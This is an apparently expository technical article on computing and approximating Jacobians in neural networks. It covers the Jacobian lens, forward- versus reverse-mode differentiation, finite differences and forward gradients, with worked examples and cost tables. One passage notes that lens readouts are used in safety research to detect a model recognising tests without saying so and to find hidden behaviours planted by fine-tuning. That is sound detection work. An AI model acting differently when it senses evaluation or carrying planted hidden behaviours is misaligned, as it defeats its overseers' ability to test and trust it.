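# Estimating large Jacobians in neural networks with random sketches and forward-mode differentiation

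## What a Jacobian is and what researchers read from it

A Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of a function with several inputs and outputs. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j when the other inputs stay fixed. In a neural network, the inputs and outputs are usually the activations of two layers, the numbers the network computes on its way from text to prediction. The Jacobian then describes how a small change in the earlier layer alters the later one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, use Jacobians to find out how a model's intermediate activations affect its output. In large language models, these matrices have tens of millions of entries, and the standard software for derivatives never produces a whole matrix, so researchers want to estimate them, or the useful parts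 of them, from a limited number of computations.

A function of two inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1^2 + x_2^2,\; 3x_2 - 4x_1).$$

The first output has derivatives $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, and the second has $-4$ and $3$. At the point (3, 4), where the function returns (25, 0), the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying J by a small nudge to the input predicts the change in the output. For a nudge of (0.01, 0.02), the prediction is (0.22, 0.02). Recomputing the function at (3.01, 4.02) gives a true change of (0.2205, 0.02). The gap of 0.0005 comes from the curvature of the squares, and it shrinks faster than the nudge does. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that in language models, too, the linear prediction is exact in the limit of small nudges, but its usable range is short where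 curvature is large. J also depends on the input at which it is computed, and at (−3, −4) its first row is (−6, −8).

### The matrix inside a language model

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The number of coordinates in this vector is the hidden size, d. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get a score for every possible next token.

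The residual stream after layer ℓ at position t is a vector $h_{\ell,t}$ of length d, the model's hidden size. A small change to this vector passes through the remaining layers and spreads to later positions through attention, the mechanism by which a position takes in information from earlier ones. Each pair of positions t and t′ ≥ t therefore has a d × d Jacobian, $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$. In our running example, a large model with a hidden size of 7,168, each Jacobian has about 51.4 million entries, and a text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions at every layer.

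### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reduced all of this to one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over source positions t, target positions t′ from t onwards, and prompts. They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling pretraining data. Their pseudocode sums over the target positions instead of averaging them. For sequences of equal length, this gives a constant multiple of the average over all pairs, and scale doesn't affect the readout. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, they stopped the derivative one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

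The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this matrix to an activation in place of all the layers after ℓ:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling of the vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are those that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over contexts. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ corresponds to one token, and Gurnee and colleagues call that row the token's J-lens vector. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation.

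When given one of their prompts, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. At intermediate layers the lens readout includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and let the computation continue, the model's top answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps made the answer matching the swapped-in word the top answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

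The swaps matter because the mathematics alone does not justify the readout. A derivative predicts the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies $J_\ell$ by an entire activation. In the two-by-two example, J times the input (3, 4) is (50, 0), while the function returns (25, 0). Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with two older readouts on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly, which is equivalent to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, and the tuned lens trains a linear map plus an offset to match the model's final output. The J-lens recovered the intermediate concepts best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, includes a partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual and typing-error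 results replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that the lens works mainly on single tokens, so it can miss a concept that has no one-token name. The readouts are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Researchers still use the lens for safety work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether readouts reveal that a model recognizes a test without saying so, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for hidden behaviors planted through fine-tuning.

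### Why the lens averages over prompts

A Jacobian computed from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and how that prompt uses the concept. Researchers average Jacobians over many prompts to try to isolate the general tendency.

The small function shows how. Treat the points (3, 4) and (−3, −4) as two contexts. The first row of the Jacobian changes sign between them and the second row stays the same, so the mean is

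$$\bar J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A nudge along (0.6, 0.8) moves the first output by ten times the nudge's length in both contexts, but in opposite directions, so the effect cancels in the mean Jacobian. A nudge along (−0.8, 0.6) moves the second output by only five times the nudge's length, but in the same direction in both contexts, so the effect appears in full in the mean.

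Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, put this in general form. For any input direction v of length one,

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

where a is the average size of the response to a nudge along v, $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of it that survives averaging over later token positions, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction of the remainder that survives averaging over contexts. A direction ranks high in the lens only if the product is large. The topic of a document, which pushes many later tokens the same way, does better on $\rho_\tau$ than a part of speech, which changes from word to word. The identity holds for any model. Which concepts in a large model score high is a separate matter, since Ostrow and colleagues tested their predicted rankings on two-layer transformers of hidden size 128, trained on artificial sequences.

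Jacobians have several uses besides Anthropic's lens. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) traces a prediction back to the input tokens that influenced it most. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses the matrix to link sparse features on either side of a layer's computation. Sparse features are recurring patterns that an auxiliary network extracts from activations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) uses a mean Jacobian from a handful of examples to decode relations such as singular to plural. This method reproduced GPT-J's own answer for 90% of new words on word-form relations and 40% on other kinds. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) alters the derivative so that the resulting matrices reproduce a model's output almost exactly for one given text.

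### What makes the matrix hard to get

Computing a large Jacobian is harder than storing it. At four bytes per entry, the lens matrix for one layer of the running example takes about 206 megabytes. But automatic differentiation, the technique software uses to compute derivatives through a network, gives only one product per pass, either J times a chosen vector or a chosen vector times J. In the example at (3, 4), multiplying J by the vector (1, 0) gives its first column, (6, −4), and multiplying (1, 0) by J gives its first row, (6, 8). Each product supplies d numbers, while J has d² entries, so Liu and colleagues count d backward passes for a full Jacobian and one for a single product.

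Computing fewer products gives only an estimate of the Jacobian, so its error needs to be measured. The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the example, it is √(36 + 64 + 16 + 9) = √125, or about 11.2. The relative error of an estimate is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the estimate and the true Jacobian, divided by the Frobenius norm of the true Jacobian.

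Singular values give a finer description. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions whose outputs are also perpendicular. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along these directions, listed from largest to smallest. In the example they are 10, along (0.6, 0.8), and 5, along (−0.8, 0.6). Their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm: 100 + 25 = 125. The accuracy of a compressed copy depends on how fast the singular values fall. Keeping only the largest one here gives a rank-one copy, with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), whose error has norm 5, or 45% of the original matrix's norm. If the smaller singular value were 0.1, the relative error would be 1%.

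Averaging Jacobians over prompts changes their singular values in ways that can't be seen from one prompt. The Jacobians at (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have singular values 10 and 5, while their mean has 5 and 0. Ostrow and colleagues compared the top 100 singular values of individual and mean Jacobians in four open language models, for the map from the middle layer to the last, and found that they also differ. A method that works on per-prompt Jacobians because their singular values fall quickly may therefore do better or worse on the mean.

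An estimator's error can come from bias, the gap between its average result and the truth, or from variance, the average squared distance of its results from their own average. Suppose the goal is to estimate the squared Frobenius norm of the example, 125, from only one column. Picking a column at random and doubling its squared length gives 104 or 146 with equal probability. These average 125, so the bias is zero, but each estimate is off by 21. Averaging many independent picks divides the typical error by the square root of their number. The rank-one copy gives 100 every time, so it has a bias of −25 and no variance, and repeating it doesn't reduce the error. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which also holds for whole matrices when distance is measured in the Frobenius norm.

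The lens matrix is already an estimate, because it is computed from 1,000 prompts rather than all the text they come from. Choosing prompts at random adds variance but no bias. The variance appears tolerable, since ten prompts were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses on Sonnet 4.5, and using more brought modest gains. Multiplying the Jacobian with random vectors, known as probes, adds further variance.

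### What one may want from the matrix

The number of products needed depends on the target, and four targets come up in practice.

- A single number, such as the Frobenius norm or the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. Random products can estimate such numbers, and the count needed for a given accuracy need not grow with the hidden size.
- A few chosen directions. To score 20 particular tokens with the lens, one needs their 20 J-lens vectors, and each is one vector-times-J product per prompt, exact for that prompt.
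- A low-rank copy, which keeps the directions the matrix stretches most. At hidden size 7,168 a copy of rank 100 takes about 1.4 million numbers in place of 51.4 million. Its accuracy depends on the singular values it leaves out.
- The whole matrix. With d² independent entries and d numbers from each product, nothing short of 7,168 products can determine it exactly in the running example, unless it has structure, such as low rank or many zeros, that a method can exploit.

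Reading a single activation requires only the vector $J_\ell h_\ell$, which takes one Jacobian-vector product per prompt. The full matrix is worth estimating when researchers want to read many activations, because each further readout then takes one multiplication by the stored matrix and no new derivatives.

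## What one forward-mode or reverse-mode pass computes

A network is a sequence of simple operations, so by the chain rule its Jacobian J is the product of the operations' Jacobians. Automatic differentiation computes J times a vector, or a vector times J, by multiplying the vector by these Jacobians one at a time, so it never has to multiply two matrices together. Forward mode computes J times a vector, starting at the input and proceeding alongside the network's own computation, while reverse mode computes a vector times J, starting at the output and working backward.

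### Both modes on a two-layer chain

Take the earlier example, $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1^2 + x_2^2,\; 3x_2 - 4x_1)$, as the first layer and add a second layer

$$g(y_1, y_2) = (y_1 y_2,\; y_1 - y_2).$$

At the point (3, 4) the first layer returns (25, 0) and the second returns (0, 25). The Jacobians of the two layers and of the whole chain are

$$J_f = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_g = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 25 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J = J_g J_f = \begin{pmatrix} -100 & 75 \\ 10 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

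Forward mode carries a tangent alongside the activations. The tangent is the rate at which the activations change when the input moves in a chosen direction v. For v = (1, 0) the steps are:

1. Start with the activations (3, 4) and the tangent (1, 0).
2. Apply the first layer. The activations become (25, 0) and the tangent becomes $J_f v$ = (6, −4).
3. Apply the second layer. The activations become (0, 25) and the tangent becomes $J_g$(6, −4) = (−100, 10).

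The final tangent is the Jacobian-vector product (JVP) Jv. Here v is one-hot, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so Jv is a column of J.

Reverse mode needs a vector u at the output, and it runs the network before it does anything with u. For u = (1, 0):

1. Run both layers and store their inputs, (3, 4) and (25, 0).
2. Multiply u by $J_g$, which depends on the stored (25, 0). This gives (0, 25).
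3. Multiply (0, 25) by $J_f$, which depends on the stored (3, 4). This gives (−100, 75).

The result is uJ, the vector-Jacobian product or VJP, and for a one-hot u it is a row of J.

Automatic differentiation software doesn't build even the small matrices $J_f$ and $J_g$. Instead, each operation has a rule for computing its output tangent from its input tangent. For multiplication by a weight matrix W, the rule multiplies the tangent by W. For a function φ that acts on each coordinate separately, the rule multiplies each tangent entry by φ′ at the current activation. Reverse mode uses the transposes of these rules.

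### What a pass costs

According to the documentation of JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, a JVP takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the function. For each operation, the JVP computes the output, the derivative, and the product of the derivative and the tangent, and each of these steps takes about the same amount of work. Only the last step depends on the tangent, so each further JVP at the same input takes about as much arithmetic as running the function once more. A VJP also takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the function.

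The modes differ much more in memory. Forward mode finishes each operation before starting the next, so its memory use does not grow with depth. Reverse mode has to store every layer's activations until the backward sweep reaches them. In *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, Qin and Huang (2026) estimate that these activations take roughly 16d bytes per token per layer in 16-bit arithmetic, where d is the hidden size. At that rate, a 32-layer model with a hidden size of 4,096 stores about 69 GB of activations for eight texts of 4,096 tokens each.

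The running example takes its dimensions from Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI that has 93 layers, according to its Hugging Face page. By the same rule, K3 would store about 1.4 GB of activations for a 128-token text and 1.1 TB for 100,000 tokens. These figures are rough because K3 sends each token through a selection of expert subnetworks and is not a standard transformer. The forward-mode tangent at 100,000 tokens takes 1.4 GB, plus working space for one layer. This memory grows with the length of the text but not with the number of layers.

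Several directions at the same input can share the activations. The software replaces the single tangent with a block of k tangents, and each layer multiplies its weights with the whole block at once. JAX does this with the function vmap. On a toy model with three weights, JAX's documentation reports that 128 JVPs take 80.2 milliseconds in a loop and 1.32 milliseconds as a batch, while 128 VJPs take 70.5 and 3.46 milliseconds. Nearly all the time for a model that small is overhead, so a large network will not speed up by factors of 61 and 20, but batching still avoids repeating the shared work. curvlinops, a PyTorch library, also batches directions for Jacobians with respect to a model's parameters. The extra memory is modest. In the running example, a block of 128 tangents for a 128-token text takes about 235 MB at two bytes per number.

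In reverse mode, once the network has run and its activations are in memory, the software can also send any number of vectors u back through the same linearization, one after another, without running the network again. Forward mode can do this only by storing the derivative of every operation, which uses the memory that forward mode normally saves. Batching is therefore the more natural way to share work in forward mode.

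### Counting passes in a transformer

Each forward-mode pass computes one column of the Jacobian and each reverse-mode pass computes one row, so forward mode takes fewer passes when a function has fewer inputs than outputs, and reverse mode when it has more. The Jacobian from one layer's residual stream to another's is d × d, so computing it in full for one prompt takes d passes in either mode.

The two modes also differ in which layers a single pass covers. A backward pass that starts from coordinate i of the final residual stream yields, at every earlier layer, row i of the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to that layer. A forward-mode pass that starts with direction v at layer ℓ yields the effect of v on every later layer.

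Averaging over token positions adds no passes. If the backward pass starts with coordinate i at all target positions, it returns the sum over targets at each source position, which is the sum the J-lens pseudocode uses. If a forward-mode pass starts with v at all source positions, it returns the sum over sources at each target position. In both cases, summing the results over the remaining positions gives the total over all source-target pairs.

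The table below gives the counts for plain JVPs and plain VJPs on one prompt, for a model with K3's dimensions.

| Wanted | Forward-mode passes | Reverse-mode passes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Jacobian from one layer to the last | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Whole Jacobians from all 92 earlier layers to the last | 659,456 | 7,168 |
| One row of each of those 92 Jacobians | 659,456 | 1 |
| Effect of one direction at one layer on all later layers | 1 | 7,168 for each later layer |

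The count of 659,456 forward-mode passes somewhat overstates the computation, because a pass that starts at layer ℓ crosses only the layers after it. The average pass crosses half the network, so the forward-mode sweep is equivalent to about 330,000 full-depth passes, which is still 46 times the reverse-mode count.

Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, fitted a J-lens to K3 and reports using 7,168 backward evaluations per passage to produce an estimate at every layer it sampled. One passage took about 5.25 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, or 2.6 seconds per evaluation. If a forward-mode pass at full depth took equally long, covering all 92 layers in forward mode would take ten days per passage. Reverse mode is therefore the obvious choice for fitting a lens at many layers.

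### When forward mode wins

Forward mode needs fewer passes than reverse mode when the direction is known and its effects are not. For example, a single forward-mode pass computes how the "spider" vector at layer 40 affects every later layer and token position. Computing the same effects with plain VJPs takes a full sweep over coordinates for each later layer.

*Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem of this form, with parameters in place of activations. The method trains a small language model to imitate a larger one, and weights each token of a training response by how much learning from it would raise the small model's reward. Each token's score is the dot product of that token's loss gradient with one fixed direction in parameter space. One JVP computes all the scores, whereas reverse mode would need a separate backward pass for every token, in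 responses of up to 32,768 tokens. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the stage that contains the JVP and the model's training update took 87.5 of the 600 seconds in each training step.

*Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports peak memory for computations of increasing length. Forward mode's memory use stayed constant, while reverse mode's grew linearly with length. With checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the rest during the backward sweep, memory use grew with the square root of length. Forward mode has its clearest advantage when each step is so simple that recomputation saves little memory. Transformer layers are more complex, and checkpointing works well on them.

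*JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses Jacobian products to make an image generator's outputs more varied, and reports timings for several ways of computing them on FLUX.1-schnell with one A100 GPU. The product $J^\top J v$, which low-rank methods need, is computed with a JVP followed by a VJP.

| Computation | Seconds | Relative to one run | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the model | 0.307 | 1.00 | 22.3 GB |
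| JVP by finite differences | 0.617 | 2.01 | 22.3 GB |
| Exact JVP | 1.733 | 5.64 | 23.5 GB |
| $J^\top J v$, with finite differences for the JVP | 1.302 | 4.24 | 35.4 GB |
| The same with checkpointing | 1.651 | 5.38 | 23.0 GB |

Reverse mode raised peak memory by 13 GB, and checkpointing removed nearly all of that increase but took 27% more time. So the memory argument for forward mode is weaker than the depth rule implies, at least for models of this kind.

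In the table, the exact JVP needed 3.00 times the arithmetic of one run, as the rule of thumb predicts, but took 5.64 times as long. Subtracting the time for the finite-difference JVP from the time for $J^\top J v$ leaves about 0.69 seconds for a VJP, so exact forward mode took two and a half times as long as reverse mode for about the same arithmetic. The most likely reason is that developers have spent years tuning GPU software for backward passes but have done very little tuning for tangents, especially in attention.

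### What attention kernels support

In each attention head, every token has a query, a key and a value. The head compares queries with keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages the values using those weights. For a text of N tokens, the scores form an N × N matrix. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation, computes this matrix in small tiles inside one fused GPU program, or kernel, and never stores the full matrix.

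The tangent of attention has a closed form. Write Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values, $d_h$ for their length, and a dot for a tangent. With scores $S = QK^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$, weights P = softmax(S) and output O = PV, Chen and colleagues give

$$\dot S = \frac{\dot Q K^\top + Q \dot K^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_i = \sum_j P_{ij} \dot S_{ij}, \qquad \dot O = P \dot V + (P \odot \dot S) V - a \odot O,$$

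where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and $a_i$ scales the whole of row i of O. The first term of $\dot O$ comes from the change in the values and the second from the change in the scores. The third corrects for the fact that softmax weights always sum to one, so raising every score in a row equally changes nothing. Each piece is a sum over keys, so a kernel can accumulate it tile by tile, as it does the output itself.

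Stock attention kernels support the backward pass but do not compute tangents. NVIDIA's *Attention*, the documentation of its cuDNN kernels, describes an option to save the statistics that the backward pass needs. *Channel Match* (2026), a paper on 3D generation, reports that FlashAttention returns no tangent. Plain PyTorch attention supports forward mode, but it stores the full N × N matrix, which did not fit in memory at the token counts *Channel Match* required.

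Groups that needed JVPs through attention have therefore written their own kernels, mostly to train image, video and 3D generators. According to *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025), an attention JVP usually takes about three times as much computation as the ordinary forward computation. The paper also adds a kernel for differentiating the JVP itself. The kernels in *Channel Match* and *Causal-rCM* (2026) compute the output and its tangent together in one pass over the tiles, and the *Causal-rCM* kernel also handles irregular attention masks for video.

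For language models, Chen and colleagues compute the attention output with FlashAttention, then run a separate tangent kernel that rebuilds the attention weights from the statistics FlashAttention saved. They also stream the model, so each GPU gathers the parameters for one group of layers, passes activations and tangents through it, and releases the parameters before moving to the next group. Forward mode makes this easy because nothing has to be kept for a backward pass.

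A public package exists too. PyPI's *recent updates for jvp-flash-attention* (2026) lists version 0.14.0, from March 2026, as a FlashAttention kernel with second-order derivatives. The project file in uithub's *jvp flash attention*, a copy of the code repository, still classes it as beta.

None of this applies directly to K3, the running example. Of its 93 attention layers, 69 use KDA, a recurrent mechanism without a softmax, so forward mode would need another tangent rule for those layers and another kernel to run fast.

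### Finite differences

The simplest substitute for a JVP needs no derivative code at all. One runs the network at x and at x + εv, subtracts the outputs and divides by ε:

$$\frac{F(x + \varepsilon v) - F(x)}{\varepsilon} = Jv + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} F''(x)[v, v] + \dots$$

Here $F''(x)[v,v]$ is the second derivative along v, so the error from curvature is proportional to the step ε. The central version runs the network at x + εv and x − εv and divides the difference between the outputs by 2ε. This cancels the curvature term and leaves an error proportional to ε². Both versions take two runs if the output at x has not already been computed.

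Rounding error limits how small the step ε can usefully be. If each output has a relative rounding error η, dividing by ε magnifies it to about η/ε. For a function whose values and derivatives are of order one, the best one-sided step is around √η and leaves an error of about √η. The best central step is around $\eta^{1/3}$ and leaves an error of about $\eta^{2/3}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, η is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the errors are near 0.02% for one-sided differences and 0.002% for central differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for running language models, η is about 0.004 and the errors are around 6% and 2.5%.

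For example, along v = (0.6, 0.8) from the point (3, 4), the first output of f is (5 + ε)², and its true derivative at ε = 0 is 10. In exact arithmetic, the one-sided formula gives 10 + ε. If the computer rounds the output to bfloat16, in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, a step of 1 still gives 11, but a step of 0.01 gives 12.5 because 25.1001 rounds to 25.125. A step of 0.001 gives 0 because 25.010001 rounds to 25.

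Zhang and colleagues used a large finite-difference step, a probe of length 4 on inputs of length about 256. Finite differences and exact JVPs led to similar trade-offs between image variety and quality, but finite differences took 2.01 times the compute of one run and exact JVPs took 5.64 times. This is good evidence that finite differences suit their purpose, which only requires a direction that changes the image a lot. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of individual entries of Jv, which a lens readout depends on.

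Finite differences have a further problem in mixture-of-experts models. K3 picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and a small perturbation can change which ones it picks. The output then jumps, and the finite-difference formula divides that jump by ε. An exact JVP keeps the selection fixed, so it doesn't include these jumps.

Finite differences run on any inference software, including kernels that support no derivatives, and they store nothing. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) compares them with forward mode for training. Forward mode gives the exact directional derivative, but it uses more memory than plain evaluations even when well implemented, and a naive implementation may save no memory over reverse mode.

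### A JVP from two backward passes

Reverse mode can also produce a JVP exactly. The VJP uJ is a linear function of u, so its dot product with a fixed v is the number uJv, whose gradient with respect to u is Jv for any value of u. In the two-layer chain, uJ = (−100u₁ + 10u₂, 75u₁ + 5u₂). Its dot product with v = (1, 0) is −100u₁ + 10u₂, whose gradient is (−100, 10), the first column of J. The software runs one backward pass to build uJ, records that pass, and differentiates through the record.

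Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability without the Relation*, used this double-backward construction for a variant of the J-lens. They asked why a linear map reproduces a model's answers well for some relations, such as country to capital, and badly for others, such as person to father. Their entity lens uses no information about the relation. It takes Jacobians on the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filled in with reference entities of the same type as the subject, and averages the products of these Jacobians with the subject's activation. Across 28 relations on OLMo-3-7B, the higher the lens ranked the model's answers, the better a linear map fitted to that relation tended to reproduce them (correlation 0.765).

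Each product took a constant number of passes, while a full Jacobian would have taken one pass per hidden coordinate. The relations had between 19 and 994 entries, and each entry needed its own product with every reference Jacobian. With several thousand entries, storing the matrix would have started to save computation. Reproducing the whole project, with seven models, takes about 35 GPU-hours on A100s.

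The construction also has a problem with attention, because differentiating through a backward pass requires second derivatives. In the PyTorch forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user who wanted second derivatives of a GPT model with the built-in fused kernel got an error saying that the derivative of FlashAttention's backward step "is not implemented". Rohweder and colleagues switched to unfused attention in 32-bit arithmetic for this reason. This adds little overhead on a short prompt about one entity, but on long texts the N × N matrices again take up memory, as does the record of the first backward pass.

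### Forward gradients: one probe for a scalar loss

When the output is one number, such as a training loss, the Jacobian shrinks to a single row, the gradient g. One backward pass delivers all of it. One JVP delivers only g·v, the slope in direction v. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, proposed to draw v at random and use

$$\hat g = (g \cdot v)\, v$$

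as an estimate of the gradient, which they called the forward gradient. It is unbiased if the entries of v are independent with mean zero and variance one. Take g = (6, 8), the first row of $J_f$, and entries of ±1. The probe (1, 1) gives (14, 14) and the probe (1, −1) gives (−2, 2). The two opposite probes repeat these results, and the average is (6, 8).

The trouble is the variance. Let v have P independent standard normal entries. Coordinate i of the estimate is $\hat g_i = \sum_j g_j v_j v_i$, and its mean square is

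$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_i^2] = \sum_{j,k} g_j g_k\, \mathbb{E}[v_j v_k v_i^2].$$

The expectation on the right is zero unless j = k. It equals 1 when j = k ≠ i, and 3 when all three indices agree. The sum is therefore $\|g\|^2 + 2g_i^2$, and subtracting the squared mean $g_i^2$ leaves a variance of $\|g\|^2 + g_i^2$. Every coordinate thus picks up noise from the whole gradient. Averaging K independent probes divides the variance by K, and adding up the coordinates gives

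$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2}{\|g\|^2} = \frac{P + 1}{K}.$$

For the gradient with respect to one residual-stream vector of the running example, P is 7,168, and a single random probe has a typical error of 85 times the gradient's length. Reducing the error to 10% of that length takes about 717,000 random probes. Probing the 7,168 one-hot directions would give the gradient exactly, and so would one backward pass.

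Training can tolerate some of this noise because it averages over many steps, and "Gradients without Backpropagation" reports training up to twice as fast in some cases. But P is then the number of parameters, which is large in most neural networks, so later work has tried to estimate the gradient from random directions in a space with fewer dimensions.

Qin and Huang compute the gradient of the network's last layer, the head, with an explicit formula and use random probes only for the layers below it, the trunk. In their 16-million-parameter language model, the head has 80% of the parameters but only about a quarter of the squared gradient, so this split reduces the variance of each trunk coordinate by a factor of just 1.35. The variance summed over all coordinates falls by a factor of 6.8.

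They trained the model on text from Wikipedia and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With four probes per step, a pure forward gradient reached 2,885. The split alone lowered that to 1,733, but leaving the trunk at its random starting values gave 668. The split method reached 387 only after they cut the trunk's step size to 3%. Backpropagation under the same conditions reached 150. The split method used 35% less memory than backpropagation and took 3.2 times as long per step. These are single runs of a small model, and a simple count of word pairs in the training text reached 198, which is better than any of the forward-gradient methods.

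*Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (Wang, Markou and Campbell, 2025) uses the network's structure to choose the guesses. An earlier method by Singhal and colleagues multiplies a random vector by the transposed Jacobian to the next layer, so that the guess falls where a gradient could lie. This lowers the variance but adds bias, because the guesses no longer cover all directions equally. Wang and colleagues keep only the ten directions with the largest singular values and weight them equally. On a small image-like dataset, in networks with three hidden layers of 128 units, the variance fell from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the bias from 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The drop in bias is partly due to smaller gradients in the runs that trained better, so it can't be attributed to the estimator alone.

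Training accuracy after 300 passes through the data shows the benefit growing with width, and also how far the method remains from backpropagation.

| Layer width | Random guesses for all weights | Singhal and colleagues' method | Ten leading directions | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12% | 27% | 27% | 54% |
| 128 | 12% | 31% | 32% | 71% |
| 256 | 18% | 38% | 43% | 89% |
| 512 | 18% | 49% | 58% | 100% |

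Ten directions were enough at both width 128 and width 512 because they captured most of the true gradient. Using a nearly unbiased variant with higher variance did not help. At width 256 it reached 37%, compared with 43% for the ten directions. Finding the directions slowed training, however. At width 512, on a laptop with unoptimized code, training took 40 hours with exact singular value decompositions and 6 hours with a fast approximation, compared with 26 minutes for the earlier method.

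## Computing the whole matrix exactly, and what it costs at frontier size

Anthropic's recipe for the J-lens computes each prompt's Jacobian exactly, so the choice of prompts is the only source of sampling error. For each prompt, it runs one forward pass and then d backward passes, one for each output coordinate. Researchers call this fitting the lens, although it involves no training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that the lens must be fitted once per model, whereas the older logit lens needs no fitting.

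### The published algorithm

The appendix of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the procedure as pseudocode. For each prompt:

1. Run the model once and keep the residual stream at every layer and token position.
2. Pick an output coordinate i. At every position of the target layer, set the derivative to 1 for coordinate i and to 0 for all the others.
3. Run a backward pass. At every earlier layer and position it leaves a vector of length d, which gives the effect of a nudge there on coordinate i, summed over all target positions.
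4. At each layer, average these vectors over the source positions. The result is row i of that layer's Jacobian for this prompt.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other d − 1 coordinates.

After the last prompt, the per-prompt matrices are averaged entry by entry, separately for each layer.

For a text of two tokens, let A be the Jacobian from the first position to itself, B the one from the first position to the second, and C the one from the second position to itself. The Jacobian from the second position to the first is zero because a position can't attend to later ones. The pass for coordinate i returns row i of A + B at the first position and row i of C at the second. Averaging over the two positions gives row i of (A + B + C)/2. The pass doesn't separate A from B, but the lens uses only their sum.

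Most people who fit lenses leave out some positions. A common choice is to skip the first 16, because many attention heads put large weights on the opening tokens of a text whatever those tokens are, which makes the derivatives there atypical. Fireworks AI skipped the first 16 positions and the last one for its lens on Kimi K3, which left 22 of the 39 tokens in its example passage. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which fits lenses to Mamba models, gives the estimator for such cases. The estimator sums over the valid target positions, averages over the valid source positions within each prompt, and then weights every prompt equally, regardless of length.

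These conventions are easy to get wrong. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts that each returned plausible numbers, with the errors found only by comparing the results with a published lens. One convention is that layer ℓ in the reference code means the residual stream as it leaves block ℓ.

### Batching the coordinates and sharing the layers

A backward pass over 128 tokens gives a modern GPU little arithmetic to do, so the GPU spends much of its time loading weights. The usual remedy is to batch B copies of the prompt and assign each copy a different output coordinate. Each pass then returns B rows of the Jacobian, and the full matrix takes d/B passes. The total arithmetic stays the same, but the GPU loads each weight once for every B coordinates.

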